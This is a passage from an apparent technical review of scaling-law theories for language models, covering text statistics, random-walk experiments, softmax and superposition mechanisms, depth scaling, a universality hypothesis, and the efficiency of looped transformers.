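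Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to log-log plots of the loss without subtracting an offset, so 0.185 is not comparable with the 0.37 from the Chinchilla refit. Omitting the offset affects their own test less, because at a given loss it lowers the slopes against context and against data by the same factor, so the ratio of the two slopes should still be 2β. The agreement is therefore better evidence for how fast the horizon grows than for the exact value of γ.

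The theory covers only training limited by data, so it does not predict the exponents for parameters or compute. The experiments reached horizons of only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can have context windows of over 100,000. In WikiText, correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. If the theory is right, the exponent for data should change once a training set is large enough to push the horizon past that point. By contrast, *Neural Scaling Universality* argues that later training follows a one-third law regardless of such statistics.

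### The route through word frequencies

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* connects the statistics of text to the loss without using the decay of correlations. It starts from Zipf's law, in which the probability of the kth most common word is proportional to k^(-1/h), with h between 0 and 1.

Heaps' law describes how the number of different words grows with the length of a text. By Hutter's reasoning about seen and unseen items, a text of t words contains roughly t^h different words, so the chance that the next word is new falls as t^(h-1). At h = 0.8, a text 10 times as long has about 6 times as many different words.

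Under Hilberg's hypothesis, the total uncertainty in a text of t tokens has one part that grows in proportion to t and another that grows as t^h. To derive this from Heaps' law, the paper uses a model called the Santa Fe process. Each token consists of a topic number and a bit permanently attached to that topic, like a yes-or-no fact. The bit is unpredictable the first time its topic comes up and known from then on, so the t^h part of the uncertainty grows with the number of different topics mentioned.

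A language model trained on D tokens cannot learn facts that never appear in them, so its loss exceeds E by at least an amount proportional to D^(h-1). The exponent for data is therefore at most 1 − h. Similarly, a model that can store N bits can hold only about N facts, which limits the exponent for parameters to at most (1 − h)/h.

If the topics are drawn independently, the exponents equal these limits, and the formulas of Hutter and the quantization model come from this case. For text in general, they are only upper limits. The paper's values of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters are the limits at h = 0.8, an estimate from a text-compression program. The Chinchilla refit gives higher exponents, 0.37 for data and 0.35 for parameters. The data limit would reach 0.37 only if h were 0.63 or less. The theorem concerns the loss on the hardest test passages, though, and the average loss may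 fall faster.

Each step has its own assumptions. The step from Zipf's law to Heaps' law assumes a limit on how much one occurrence of a word can raise the chance of another. The step to Hilberg's hypothesis assumes that text can be broken down into separate facts, as in the Santa Fe process. The step to the loss treats the number of parameters as a limit on the information a model holds, and its treatment of compute is harder to justify, as the paper acknowledges. Zipf's law, the starting point, is also only approximate. Simple estimates for novel-length texts put its exponent near 1, which would imply an h of about 1, but direct measurements of vocabulary growth give about 0.8.

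The two theories overlap, because Hilberg's hypothesis and the law for H_n describe the same uncertainty, with γ = 1 − h. The measured values of γ therefore imply upper limits on the exponent of 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText. The observed exponents are about half to two-thirds of these limits. To reach an exponent of γ, a learner would have to use its whole training set as context. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the horizon grows only as D^0.57 for TinyStories and D^0.53 for WikiText, so learning is slower.

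### Whether the statistics point to a grammar

Neither statistic in the formula is proof of recursion. The Santa Fe process has no grammar, yet it obeys Hilberg's hypothesis even when its topics are drawn independently, so that the order of its tokens carries no information. Power-law correlations also occur without a grammar. Lin and Tegmark give the example of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbors. At the critical temperature, the boundary between order and disorder, correlations in the grid fall as a power of distance.

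*Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tested the grammar explanation directly, using syntax trees of about a million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and trees from English Wikipedia and a collection of Japanese texts. Correlations between parts of speech fell as a power of distance in the sentence, but the trees lacked the properties needed to explain this.

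Correlation fell as a power law along the real trees, rather than exponentially as in the worked example above. The other condition was that distance in the sentence grows exponentially with distance on the tree, but in the newspaper sentences it grew as distance on the tree to the power 0.72, more slowly than in direct proportion. English sentences tend to branch to one side, so a long path through the tree often covers few words. The real trees also broke a basic rule of these grammars, which is that once the categories of two phrases are fixed, what goes into one is independent of what goes into the other.

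Nakaishi and colleagues then built a grammar of the required kind from the rule frequencies in the newspaper trees. Even in the sentences it generated, correlation did not fall exponentially along the tree, because the trees were too small for Lin and Tegmark's theorem to apply. This is a problem for any attempt to use the theorem to explain correlations within a single sentence. The results depend on how linguists draw syntax trees, and the researchers merged the labels into only 11 categories, but alternative analyses gave similar results.

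Recursion could still be responsible at a larger scale, since texts have sentences nested inside paragraphs and paragraphs inside sections. Nakaishi and colleagues could not test this because existing collections of texts annotated for this structure are too small. They also suggest looking at critical phenomena like those in the Ising model.

The newspaper sentences average about 30 words, and Cagnetta and colleagues tested their formula at horizons of a few tens of tokens. Their match therefore comes from roughly the range in which the syntax trees fail to explain the correlations. This does not affect the formula, which uses only measured values of γ and β, whatever produces them. In the random hierarchy model, changing the grammar changes the exponent. A comparable test for natural language would alter the nesting of real text while preserving its word frequencies, then check whether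 β and the exponent for data change as the formula predicts.

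## Power laws without power laws in the data

Most of the theories so far trace the exponent to a power law in the data, whether in its spectrum, the frequencies of skills or the decay of correlations. If that were the only source, data without power laws would produce no scaling law. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this by training transformers on random walks, and still found scaling laws. Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and colleagues at MIT go further and argue that the exponents of language models come from the architecture and the training process, and stay nearly the same whatever the data.

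### A random walk on a random graph

An Erdős–Rényi graph is a set of points, called nodes, in which every pair has the same small chance of being linked. The main experiment used a graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 links, or edges, so a node has 13 neighbors on average. A walker starts at one node and at each step moves to a neighbor chosen with equal probability. Each node is a token, and the model has to predict the next one.

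Nothing in these data follows a power law. Each node has about 13 neighbors, so no node appears much more often than the others, and the walk is equally likely to move to any neighbor. The walk is a Markov process, so its correlations fade exponentially. The data also contain no nesting, so a scaling law does not require recursively structured data.

The models had two layers and a context of 50 tokens. For each size of model and dataset, the researchers tried 14 learning rates and kept the best result. They fitted each curve with its own offset. The exponents averaged 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data.

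To check that the curves were power laws, they also fitted an exponential, a + be^(-cx). Its squared error was 7 times as large as the power law's for parameters and 24 times as large for data. The paper claims a factor of 50 to 100 for data in every experiment, but the errors it lists give factors from about 6 to about 390.

Fitting better than an exponential is weak evidence for a power law. An exponential has a single characteristic scale and is flat a short way beyond it, so almost any curve that falls gradually over several powers of ten will fit better. Comparing the power law with a stretched exponential, or with a power law whose slope changes partway, would be a stricter test. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the fitted constants shifted with the range of points they included, and that the random-graph results needed a careful search over training settings. The experiment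 is therefore better evidence for a gradual decline than for an exact power law.

### What simple counting achieves

The simplest method for this task produces a power law in the amount of data, which makes such a law less surprising. The method counts how often each node follows each other node and uses the observed shares as probabilities. If a node has k neighbors and has appeared n times, random errors in its shares raise the expected loss at that node by (k − 1)/(2n).

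With D tokens, a node of frequency p appears about pD times. Its contribution to the average loss is p(k − 1)/(2pD), so the frequency cancels. Adding up the contributions of all 8,192 nodes gives

L − E ≈ 49,000/D

With 10 million tokens, counting would come within 0.005 nats of the floor, which is about 2.6 nats for this graph.

Counting thus has an exponent of 1, as in the variance-limited regime of Bahri and colleagues. The transformer's exponent is only 0.75, so it needs 2.5 times as much data to halve the remaining loss, while counting needs twice as much. The question is therefore why the transformer's exponent is below 1. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect the training procedure, since a model that sees each token once takes fewer training steps when it has less data.

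Counting does not explain a power law in the number of parameters. The paper suggests that training may find good solutions more easily as a model grows, or that power laws may develop in the model's internal activations even when the data have none. It adds that the law for parameters might disappear with the ideal training method for each model size, because training often fails to find solutions that small models could represent.

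### How the exponents change with the data

Barkeshli and colleagues repeated the experiment on other graphs and on increasingly realistic text. The training settings are the same for the last four rows of the table.

| Training data | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes, 5,000 edges | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes, 53,292 edges | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes, 2 million edges | 2.44 | 1.36 |
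| Scale-free graph, 8,192 nodes, 49,131 edges | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Bigrams from English | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| English web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

In the scale-free graph, the number of neighbors per node follows a power law, so a few nodes have very many. Adding this power law barely changed the exponent for data and changed the exponent for parameters only moderately. Changing the size of an ordinary random graph had a far larger effect.

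The bigram data preserve only how often one token follows another in English. The researchers treated these frequencies as a graph with about 50,000 nodes and 33 million edges and again generated random walks on it. The transformer-generated texts restore some of the longer-range structure. The exponent for parameters fell from 0.98 for bigrams to 0.50 for English, but nearly all of that drop occurred between bigrams and text from a one-layer transformer.

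The training recipe also seems to matter. These experiments used maximal update parameterization, which sets how the initial weights and learning rates change with the network's width. With the conventional method, the exponents for English were 0.35 for parameters and 0.51 for data. That run also used a longer context and larger batches, so the comparison is preliminary.

### Softmax and the one-third law

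*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for a power law in the training process itself. A language model's last layer gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing each result by their sum. To give one token a probability near 1, a model has to raise that token's logit far above the others, and this gets slower as training goes on.

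Their simplified model is a single layer, the student, which learns to copy the outputs of a fixed teacher. Let β be the typical spread of the student's logits and β* that of the teacher's. The student's weights soon point in the right direction, and from then on they mainly have to grow. When β is large but still far below β*, the teacher is almost certain of its top choice on nearly every input. The student is too, except where its two highest logits are nearly tied. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* shows why these close calls matter. If the data are varied enough to include gaps of every size down to zero, the share of inputs with a near tie is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss:

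L ∝ 1/β

Gradient descent changes β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/β². With τ for training time, this gives

dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β²

so β³ grows in proportion to τ, and therefore

L ∝ τ^(-1/3)

Doubling β halves the loss but takes eight times as much total training time τ, the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If the learning rate and batch size stay fixed and the model sees each token once, τ is proportional to D, and the exponent for data is also 1/3. The derivation uses no spectrum or list of frequencies.

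The power law appears only for a particular range of β. With a vocabulary of n tokens and logits that follow a bell curve, β must be well above √(2 ln n), or softmax is nearly linear and the loss falls roughly exponentially. β must also be well below β*, because the final approach to the teacher is also exponential. In simulations with 128 possible outputs, the power law appeared only when the teacher's outputs were sharply peaked.

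It is uncertain whether language models train in that range. Liu and colleagues took Chinchilla's loss floor of 1.69 nats as an upper limit on the entropy of the next token and calculated that β* for language must be at least 6.87. The lower threshold for the same vocabulary is 4.55. They conclude that language is peaked enough, but if β* were 6.87, no value of β could be both far above 4.55 and far below β*. The condition may still hold, because 6.87 is only a lower limit and many tokens are much more predictable than average, but the calculation does not establish that it does.

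Liu and colleagues found stronger evidence in real training runs. After subtracting a fitted floor, they found that the loss of Pythia models fell with an exponent close to 1/3, and that models of different sizes followed the same curve. OLMo, another open model family, behaved similarly. Pythia's logits at first spread at about the predicted rate, then stopped spreading, but the loss kept falling as before. Liu and colleagues attribute this later decline to weights that change direction without growing. They saw the same behavior in some simulations, but their derivation does not cover it.

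The September follow-up places the bottleneck in the softmax of the attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current prediction. In simulations with two softmax functions, either one could produce the exponent of 1/3 if it had to learn a peaked distribution. In Pythia, the logits of some attention heads kept growing at close to the predicted rate late in training, while those of the output layer did not. This accounts for the plateau. But the proposed cause changed within seven months while the predicted exponent stayed the same, so agreement with 1/3 is weak evidence about which part of the model is responsible.

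### Superposition and the width of a model

The second mechanism concerns width, m, which is the number of entries in the vector a model uses to store information about a token. A model with a few thousand entries per vector has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, plus any abstract features it has learned. At most m vectors can be at right angles to each other, so the model must either leave some features out or let their vectors overlap, which is called superposition.

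*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies this choice with a small network that compresses a list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs it. Under weak superposition, the network stores roughly the m most common features and drops the rest. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, so it follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. If the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(-s), with s above 1, the loss falls as m^(-(s-1)), by the same tail sum as in the quantization model.

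Under strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. How much two vectors interfere depends on the square of their overlap. If one draws m directions at right angles, the squares of a unit vector's components along them add up to 1, so each is 1/m on average. Two randomly oriented vectors therefore have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and

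L ∝ 1/m

At a width of 1,000, the typical squared overlap is 0.001, and doubling the width halves it. Feature frequencies affect the coefficient but not the exponent.

Liu and colleagues tested this prediction directly, and it held. They switched between weak and strong superposition by changing weight decay, a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights. They used 10,240 features whose frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power of rank. All three patterns gave a power law with an exponent close to 1 under strong superposition, but only the power-law frequencies gave a power law under weak superposition.

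The exponent does depend on the data when frequencies fall steeply. A few poorly stored features then dominate the loss, and the exponent rises toward 2(s − 1), which exceeds 1 once s is above 1.5. Word frequencies have an s near 1, within the range where the exponent does not depend on the data.

The small network has no transformer layers and minimizes squared error instead of the loss used to train language models. Its relevance to those models depends on measurements in four open model families, where Liu and colleagues found strong superposition and a loss that fell with width with an exponent close to 1. Larger models in such families usually also have more layers, so it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to width.

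### Similar layers and the depth of a model

Depth, ℓ, is the number of layers. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the vector it receives and passes the result on. Traditionally, successive layers are thought to build increasingly abstract features. If so, the vectors for simple inputs should stop changing early, and a deeper model should add new kinds of processing after those in a shallower model.

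Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found little sign of this in Pythia. In the 410-million-parameter model, 99.6 percent of tokens received updates of similar size throughout the middle layers. Most of the exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper models, each middle layer made smaller updates, with an average size roughly proportional to 1/ℓ.

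They explain this as averaging. Suppose every layer makes its own noisy estimate of the whole transformation and contributes 1/ℓ of the result. If the errors are independent, the error of the average is proportional to ℓ^(-1/2). Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so

L ∝ 1/ℓ

The layers might instead be small steps along a smooth path, like the steps in a numerical simulation of motion. Each step then has an error proportional to 1/ℓ². Adding ℓ independent errors of that size gives a total proportional to ℓ^(-3/2), so the loss falls as ℓ^(-3). Doubling the depth would cut this part of the loss by a factor of eight instead of two.

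Both cases appeared in experiments with a 128-layer teacher and students of 6 to 48 layers. When all the teacher's layers were identical, which makes its path smooth, the exponent for depth reached 3 after enough training. When the layers were unrelated, it stayed close to 1. But students of the smooth teacher also had exponents near 1 when the target outputs were sharply peaked and training was unfinished, and both conditions could apply to language models. The case for averaging therefore also depends on the finding that successive updates in language models point in nearly unrelated directions, which would not happen on a smooth path.

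The direct measurement is imprecise. Fitting about 200 of the Chinchilla runs with separate terms for width, depth and data gave exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The depth exponent is well below 3, but its uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1 from 1.5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other mechanisms with the same exponent.

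They also left open why layers would behave so similarly. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (October 2026) looks for the answer in attention. It points out that the existing theory of simplified, linear attention ties the depth law to a power-law spectrum in the data, so the older kind of explanation remains possible for depth.

Layers run one after another, but averaging makes little use of their order. The layers act almost like independent attempts at the same problem, so averaging is not recursion. The smooth teacher is recursive because it applies the same operation 128 times to its own output, and with this teacher performance improves much faster as depth increases.

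### One formula for the whole model

*Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper by Liu and Gore from June 2026, combines the three mechanisms into one formula:

L = E + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

The term "universality class" comes from physics, where it describes very different materials that share the same exponents near a critical point. Liu and Gore propose that current language models form such a class, so data and architecture would affect the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ but not the exponents. Liu and Gore expect the same of looped models.

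A law for parameters follows from the best choice of shape. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters outside its embedding table. With N fixed, ℓ = N/(12m²), so the terms for width and depth become

c₂/m + 12c₃m²/N

The first term falls as the model gets wider, while the second rises because a wider model has fewer layers. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

c₂/m = 2c₃/ℓ

At the best shape, limited width therefore adds twice as much loss as limited depth, and the ratio m/ℓ stays constant as models grow. Width and depth then both increase as N^(1/3), so the reducible loss due to model size falls as N^(-1/3). If developers instead added only width, m would increase as N^(1/2), and the width term would fall as N^(-1/2).

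With τ proportional to D, the formula becomes the Chinchilla formula with both exponents equal to 1/3. The compute exponent is ab/(a+b), or 1/6, and the best N and D both grow as C^(1/2). Halving the reducible loss takes 8 times the parameters and 8 times the data, hence 64 times the compute. The two exponents have unrelated origins. One comes from the slow growth of logits, and the other from the parameter count growing with the square of width but only linearly with depth.

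### Tests on three families of models

Liu and Gore tested the formula on Pythia, on the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and on Farseer. In their main fits they fixed the exponents at the predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients and the floor. These fits looked good, but they can't show that other exponents would fit worse. The results in the appendices are more informative because there they let the exponents vary.

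| Data | Runs or models used | Width | Depth | Parameters | Time or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pythia | 4 of 8 models | | | | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 runs | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 runs | | | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The exponents for time and data are the most convincing evidence, because they come from three separately trained model families and lie close to a value fixed in advance. The exponents for model size match less well. Chinchilla's width exponent is about two standard errors below the prediction, and Farseer's parameter exponent is more than three below. Liu and Gore call these results "broadly consistent" with the theory.

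For Pythia, they left out the two smallest models because those models' losses did not yet follow the expected law. They then estimated the terms for width and depth by fitting three constants to the other six models' losses, and they acknowledge that this evidence is less conclusive. In Farseer, width grows in exact proportion to depth, so no analysis can separate their effects.

They also had to decide which undertrained runs to exclude, since the theory applies only to well-trained models. They dropped the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, a fifth of the total. In both cases, they chose the cutoff that made the constants of the fixed-exponent formula most precise, so the theory being tested influenced which data were used to test it. The group's two fits of the Chinchilla runs show how much such choices matter. The data exponent was 0.30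 ± 0.01 in the earlier fit and 0.34 ± 0.01 in the later one, a larger difference than either margin suggests.

The test of the compute law has a similar weakness. The best losses at each budget fit C^(-1/6) with an R-squared of 0.9995 for Chinchilla and 0.995 for Farseer. But Liu and Gore located those best points by fitting curves with the exponent already fixed at 1/3, and the Chinchilla comparison had only seven points.

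The coefficients, which are the main object of study under the hypothesis, are not well determined either. One version of the formula, with separate terms for width and depth, implies a best ratio of 36 tokens per parameter when fitted to the Chinchilla runs. A version with a single term for N, fitted to the same runs, implies about 24.

### The dispute over the data exponent

The universality hypothesis conflicts with the theory that Cagnetta and colleagues derived from the statistics of text. According to Liu and Gore, that theory predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, about half of 1/3, which varies with the kind of text. They suggest that each theory is right about a different stage of training. Early on, a model's outputs are fairly flat, softmax is nearly linear, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the outputs become peaked and the one-third law applies.

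Part of the gap may arise because Cagnetta and colleagues fit their curves without an offset for the loss floor. Where half of the loss is reducible, leaving out the offset would turn an exponent of 1/3 into 0.17, even with no change of stage. Adding an offset would not settle the disagreement, though, because it should also raise the exponent that the language theory predicts. The theories would still differ on whether TinyStories and WikiText have the same exponent once each has its own offset. One could test the two-stage idea separately by checking whether the exponent changes within a single run when the spread of the logits passes the threshold.

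The theories also disagree about the value of new text. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that more text extends the model's horizon. In the one-third account, the loss falls because the weights have more time to grow, and the data exponent is only a side effect of seeing each token once. Liu and Gore conclude that the number of steps may limit training, so reusing a sufficiently large and diverse dataset could work almost as well as collecting more text. Comparing repeated and fresh text over the same number of steps would show which effect dominates at a given scale.

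### Whether the random walks fit the hypothesis

The random-walk experiments support the MIT group's claim that a scaling law does not need a power law in the data. Liu and colleagues cite the experiments for this, but note that they do not explain why language models improve so slowly with training time. The experiments are harder to reconcile with the group's other claim, that exponents don't depend on the data.

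The models in these experiments all had two layers, so they grew only in width. Their embedding tables grew in proportion to m and their layers in proportion to m². If the loss falls as 1/m, the formula predicts an exponent for parameters between 1/2 and 1, whatever the training data. Most of the results are in or close to this range, but the exponent of 2.44 for the largest random graph is far above it, and the 0.35 for English under the conventional training recipe is below it. Bigrams and English gave 0.98 and 0.50 with the same architecture, vocabulary and training settings, although the formula predicts the same exponent for both. The exponents for data ranged from 0.41 to 1.36, all above 1/3.

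A defender of universality could reply that the formula holds only for large, well-trained models, and that two layers are very few for a theory based on averaging across layers. The walks also violate an assumption of the softmax argument. In ordinary text, one continuation often stands out, but a node's neighbors are all equally likely, so the model has no single top choice to sharpen. The hypothesis also allows other universality classes with different exponents.

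That last reply could make the hypothesis untestable. The three random graphs follow the same construction rule and differ only in their numbers of nodes and edges, yet they gave three different pairs of exponents. If each graph needs its own class, the classes predict nothing. To be testable, the hypothesis has to state in advance which data belong to the class of language models, but Liu and Gore say the boundaries between classes are unknown. They propose measuring how the coefficients respond to controlled changes in the training data. Running that experiment at the scale of real language models, with the exponents fitted rather than fixed, would test the hypothesis.

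## What an extra pass through the same layers is worth

Looped models, which reuse the same layers several times, offer the most direct test of recursion inside a model, because researchers can set the number of passes and hold other things fixed. Some studies find that looping improves a model and others find that it makes a model worse, mostly because they hold different things fixed.

### How looping separates parameters from compute

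An ordinary transformer with 20 layers stores 20 sets of weights and runs each once per token. Looped language models usually have three parts. A few opening layers, called the prelude, process the input. A middle block then runs r times, first on the prelude's output and then on its own. A few closing layers, called the coda, produce the prediction. A model with two prelude layers, four middle layers and two coda layers stores 8 layers, but when r = 4 it runs 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20.

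An extra pass reuses the same weights, so it adds no parameters, but it takes as much compute as running the same number of new layers. Most designs feed the prelude's output back into the block at the start of every pass. When Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) left this out in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, the model failed to train, with a loss of 7.40 nats instead of 2.79.

A looped model uses more compute per token than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, so comparing the two at equal parameter counts favors looping. Comparing them at equal compute per token, where the looped model usually has fewer parameters, tests whether reusing a layer is as good as adding a new one.

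### The recurrence-equivalence exponent

Schwethelm and colleagues made the second comparison. They trained models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 passes on educational web text, in 116 runs at six compute budgets from 4.6 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. To keep every model at 20 layers per token, they shrank the middle block as the number of passes rose. The models with 2, 4 and 8 passes therefore had about 61, 41 and 31 percent of the parameters of an ordinary model of the same width.

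They then fitted one formula to all the runs:

L = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(-a) + B D^(-b)

N_once is the number of parameters in the prelude and coda, and N_rec is the number in the repeated block, each counted once. The recurrence-equivalence exponent φ measures how much repeating the block helps. If φ = 0, r^φ is 1 for any number of passes r, so extra passes use compute without lowering the loss. If φ = 1, r passes through one block lower the loss as much as r separate blocks would, so a looped model matches an ordinary model that runs the same number of layers. The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53.

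For example, take an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters in 20 layers, or 50 million per layer. A looped model of the same width with four passes stores 8 layers, four of them shared and four in the prelude and coda. That comes to about 410 million parameters, including the connection that feeds the prelude's output back in. Since 4^0.46 is 1.89, the four shared layers count as 7.6 ordinary ones. Adding the prelude and coda gives 11.6 layers, so the looped model performs like an ordinary model of about 580 million parameters trained on the same number of tokens. But it runs 20 layers, so it takes as much compute to train as the model with 1 billion.

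| Passes | Layers stored | Layers run | Equivalent ordinary layers | Extra loss at the same compute (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 15.0 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 11.6 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 6 | 20 | 9.2 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

The last column compares each architecture at its own best size. Each pass is also worth less than the one before. The second pass adds 0.38 of a new block, the third and fourth together add 0.52, and the fifth through eighth together add 0.71. The paper describes a recurrence as worth roughly half a block. That is accurate for a model with four passes, where the average pass is worth 0.47 of a block, but the average is 0.69 with two passes and 0.33 with eight.

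The estimate of φ is fairly stable. It was 0.44 for the smaller budgets and 0.49 for the larger ones, and adding runs with 18 and 24 layers gave 0.47. Fixing φ at 0 made the fit clearly worse, and fixing it at 1 made it worse still. Schwethelm and colleagues call the formula a local approximation, because the benefit of more passes must eventually level off and their design allows at most 16.

A value below 1 would make sense if layers mostly average out one another's errors, which is how Liu and colleagues proposed to explain inverse depth scaling. A repeated layer may make the same errors again instead of the partly independent ones a new layer would make. The experiment did not test this explanation.

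### Training methods that change φ

φ depends on how the model is built and trained. A common way to save compute is truncated backpropagation, in which training works out corrections only for the last few passes. Schwethelm and colleagues applied it to the last half of the passes, which saved about 30 percent of the training compute per token, and spent the savings on more text. The loss fell, but φ also fell, from 0.45 to 0.38. The improvement came from the additional text, while each pass became less useful, probably because the early passes received too little training signal.

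Hyperconnections carry two parallel streams of information and mix them after each pass. Using them in place of the usual link between passes lowered the loss and raised φ to 0.65, and the two-pass model matched or beat the ordinary model at some budgets. However, Schwethelm and colleagues did not give the ordinary model hyperconnections, which might have improved it too. They expect that doing so would have a modest effect on φ.

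### Results by type of task

If looping mainly reduces the room for stored facts, it should hurt factual recall more than reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues refitted φ using the loss on the correct answers to 18 tests in four categories.

- On factual questions without a source text, φ was 0.58. The ordinary model was best at every budget, and the gap generally grew with the number of passes.
- On questions about a supplied passage, φ was 0.71. Models with two and four passes were competitive with the ordinary model, but the model with eight was consistently worse.
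- On arithmetic word problems, the differences were no larger than those between repeated training runs, so no reliable φ could be fitted.
- The same was true of simple reasoning exercises, such as looking up the value of a variable.

The order of the first two categories fits the idea that facts depend on parameters. But both values are above the 0.46 measured from ordinary text, so even factual recall suffered less than we would expect from the overall loss. The experiment can't show whether looping helps reasoning. An earlier study by Saunshi and colleagues found that looped models did about as well on reasoning as ordinary models of the same depth, but much worse on memorization.

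### More passes with the same parameters

In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that favors looping. They kept the number of parameters fixed and asked how to divide a growing compute budget between more passes and more text.

Prairie and colleagues first had to make training stable. In simplified form, each pass multiplies the model's internal state by a matrix and adds the prelude's output. If the matrix enlarges some part of the state by 10 percent per pass, that part doubles in about seven passes and eventually becomes far larger than the rest. They found that the models in failed runs had learned matrices of this kind, and they designed Parcae so that the matrix always shrinks the state.

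In models with 140 million and 370 million parameters, the best number of passes grew as about C^0.40 and the best number of tokens as about C^0.78, where C is compute. With 10 times the compute, the best number of passes is therefore about 2.5 times as large and the best number of tokens about 6 times as large. These exponents describe how to use added compute, not how fast the loss falls. They add up to more than 1 because only the middle third of the layers repeats, so doubling the passes less than doubles the compute per token.

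At the largest budget for the smaller model, 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, looping raised the average score on CORE, a set of 22 language tests, from 15.0 to 16.2. But the model without looping had only 140 million parameters and would have trained on roughly 76 billion tokens, more than 500 per parameter. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same compute would go to a much larger model trained on less text. The comparison therefore shows that looping can be a better use of compute than even more text when memory limits a model's size, but not that looping is better than adding parameters.

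The comparison with ordinary transformers has a similar limit, because it matched data and parameter count but not the number of layers run per token. Prairie and colleagues obtained better results than ordinary transformers at every size from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on CORE, nearly matching the 25.5 of an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. But it passed through the middle third of its layers eight times, so it ran about 3.3 times as many layers per token as an ordinary model of its own size.

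Earlier and larger looped models had the same advantage in compute. Huginn, a recurrent-depth model from Geiping and colleagues, and Ouro, both introduced in 2025, extended looping to about 3 billion parameters and trillions of training tokens. Schwethelm and colleagues note that these models often match much larger ordinary ones, but that training compute rises in proportion to the number of passes. These matches are evidence that looping saves parameters, but they don't show whether it changes a scaling exponent.

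### Extra passes after training

Looped models would be especially useful if users could improve a finished model by running it for more passes. Prairie and colleagues tested this and found that the loss after T passes closely followed

L(T) = L_∞ + Z e^(-zT/m)

where m is the average number of passes used in training, and L_∞, Z and z are fitted constants. Each extra pass removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, so the improvement is exponential instead of a power law. It nearly stops once T reaches m. A model trained with eight passes therefore gains little from a ninth, and nothing in this curve resembles the slow, steady improvement that comes from training larger models.

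Extra passes can even make a model worse. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) took models trained to finish in four passes and ran them for eight, which raised the loss by 0.008 to 0.042 nats. Varying the number of passes during training nearly eliminated this increase but produced no lasting benefit. According to Schwethelm and colleagues, Ouro also showed no gains beyond the depth used in training.

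### Whether looping changes an exponent

The φ in the recurrence formula is an exponent on the number of passes, separate from the exponents for N, D and C. With the number of passes fixed, r^φ is a constant and only changes a coefficient. In the four-pass example, the model counts as 0.58 times the size of an ordinary model of the same width. The fitted a is 0.20, so the parameter term in its loss is about 1.11 times as large (0.58^(-0.20)). This 11 percent increase is the same at every width.

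The formula partly assumes this result, because it gives all four architectures the same a and b. When Schwethelm and colleagues fitted each architecture separately, a varied between 0.19 and 0.25 without rising or falling consistently with the number of passes. They also trained one ordinary and one four-pass model at about 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment. The looped model's loss was 0.061 nats higher than the ordinary model's, up from 0.051 at the main experiment's largest budget. A fixed percentage penalty should shrink in nats as the reducible loss shrinks. The comparison isn't exact, because the two larger models had the same width instead of the best width for each, but there is no sign that the looped model was catching up.

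The formula also implies a power law in the number of passes, r. If nearly all the parameters were in a repeated block of fixed size, the parameter term would fall as r^(-φa), or about r^(-0.09). Doubling the passes would then reduce that term by about 6 percent. But the experiment covers only three doublings, too few to distinguish a power law from other slowly flattening curves.

Chen and colleagues report that some architectural changes raise the compute exponent. They trained eight families of models with budgets from about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs and tuned each family separately. In some families, a "boundary operator" rescales the vectors between blocks and adds the prelude's output back in. Looped models use similar steps, but the operator also works in a model that runs each layer only once. Other families start training with two passes through the middle block and switch to four partway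 through.

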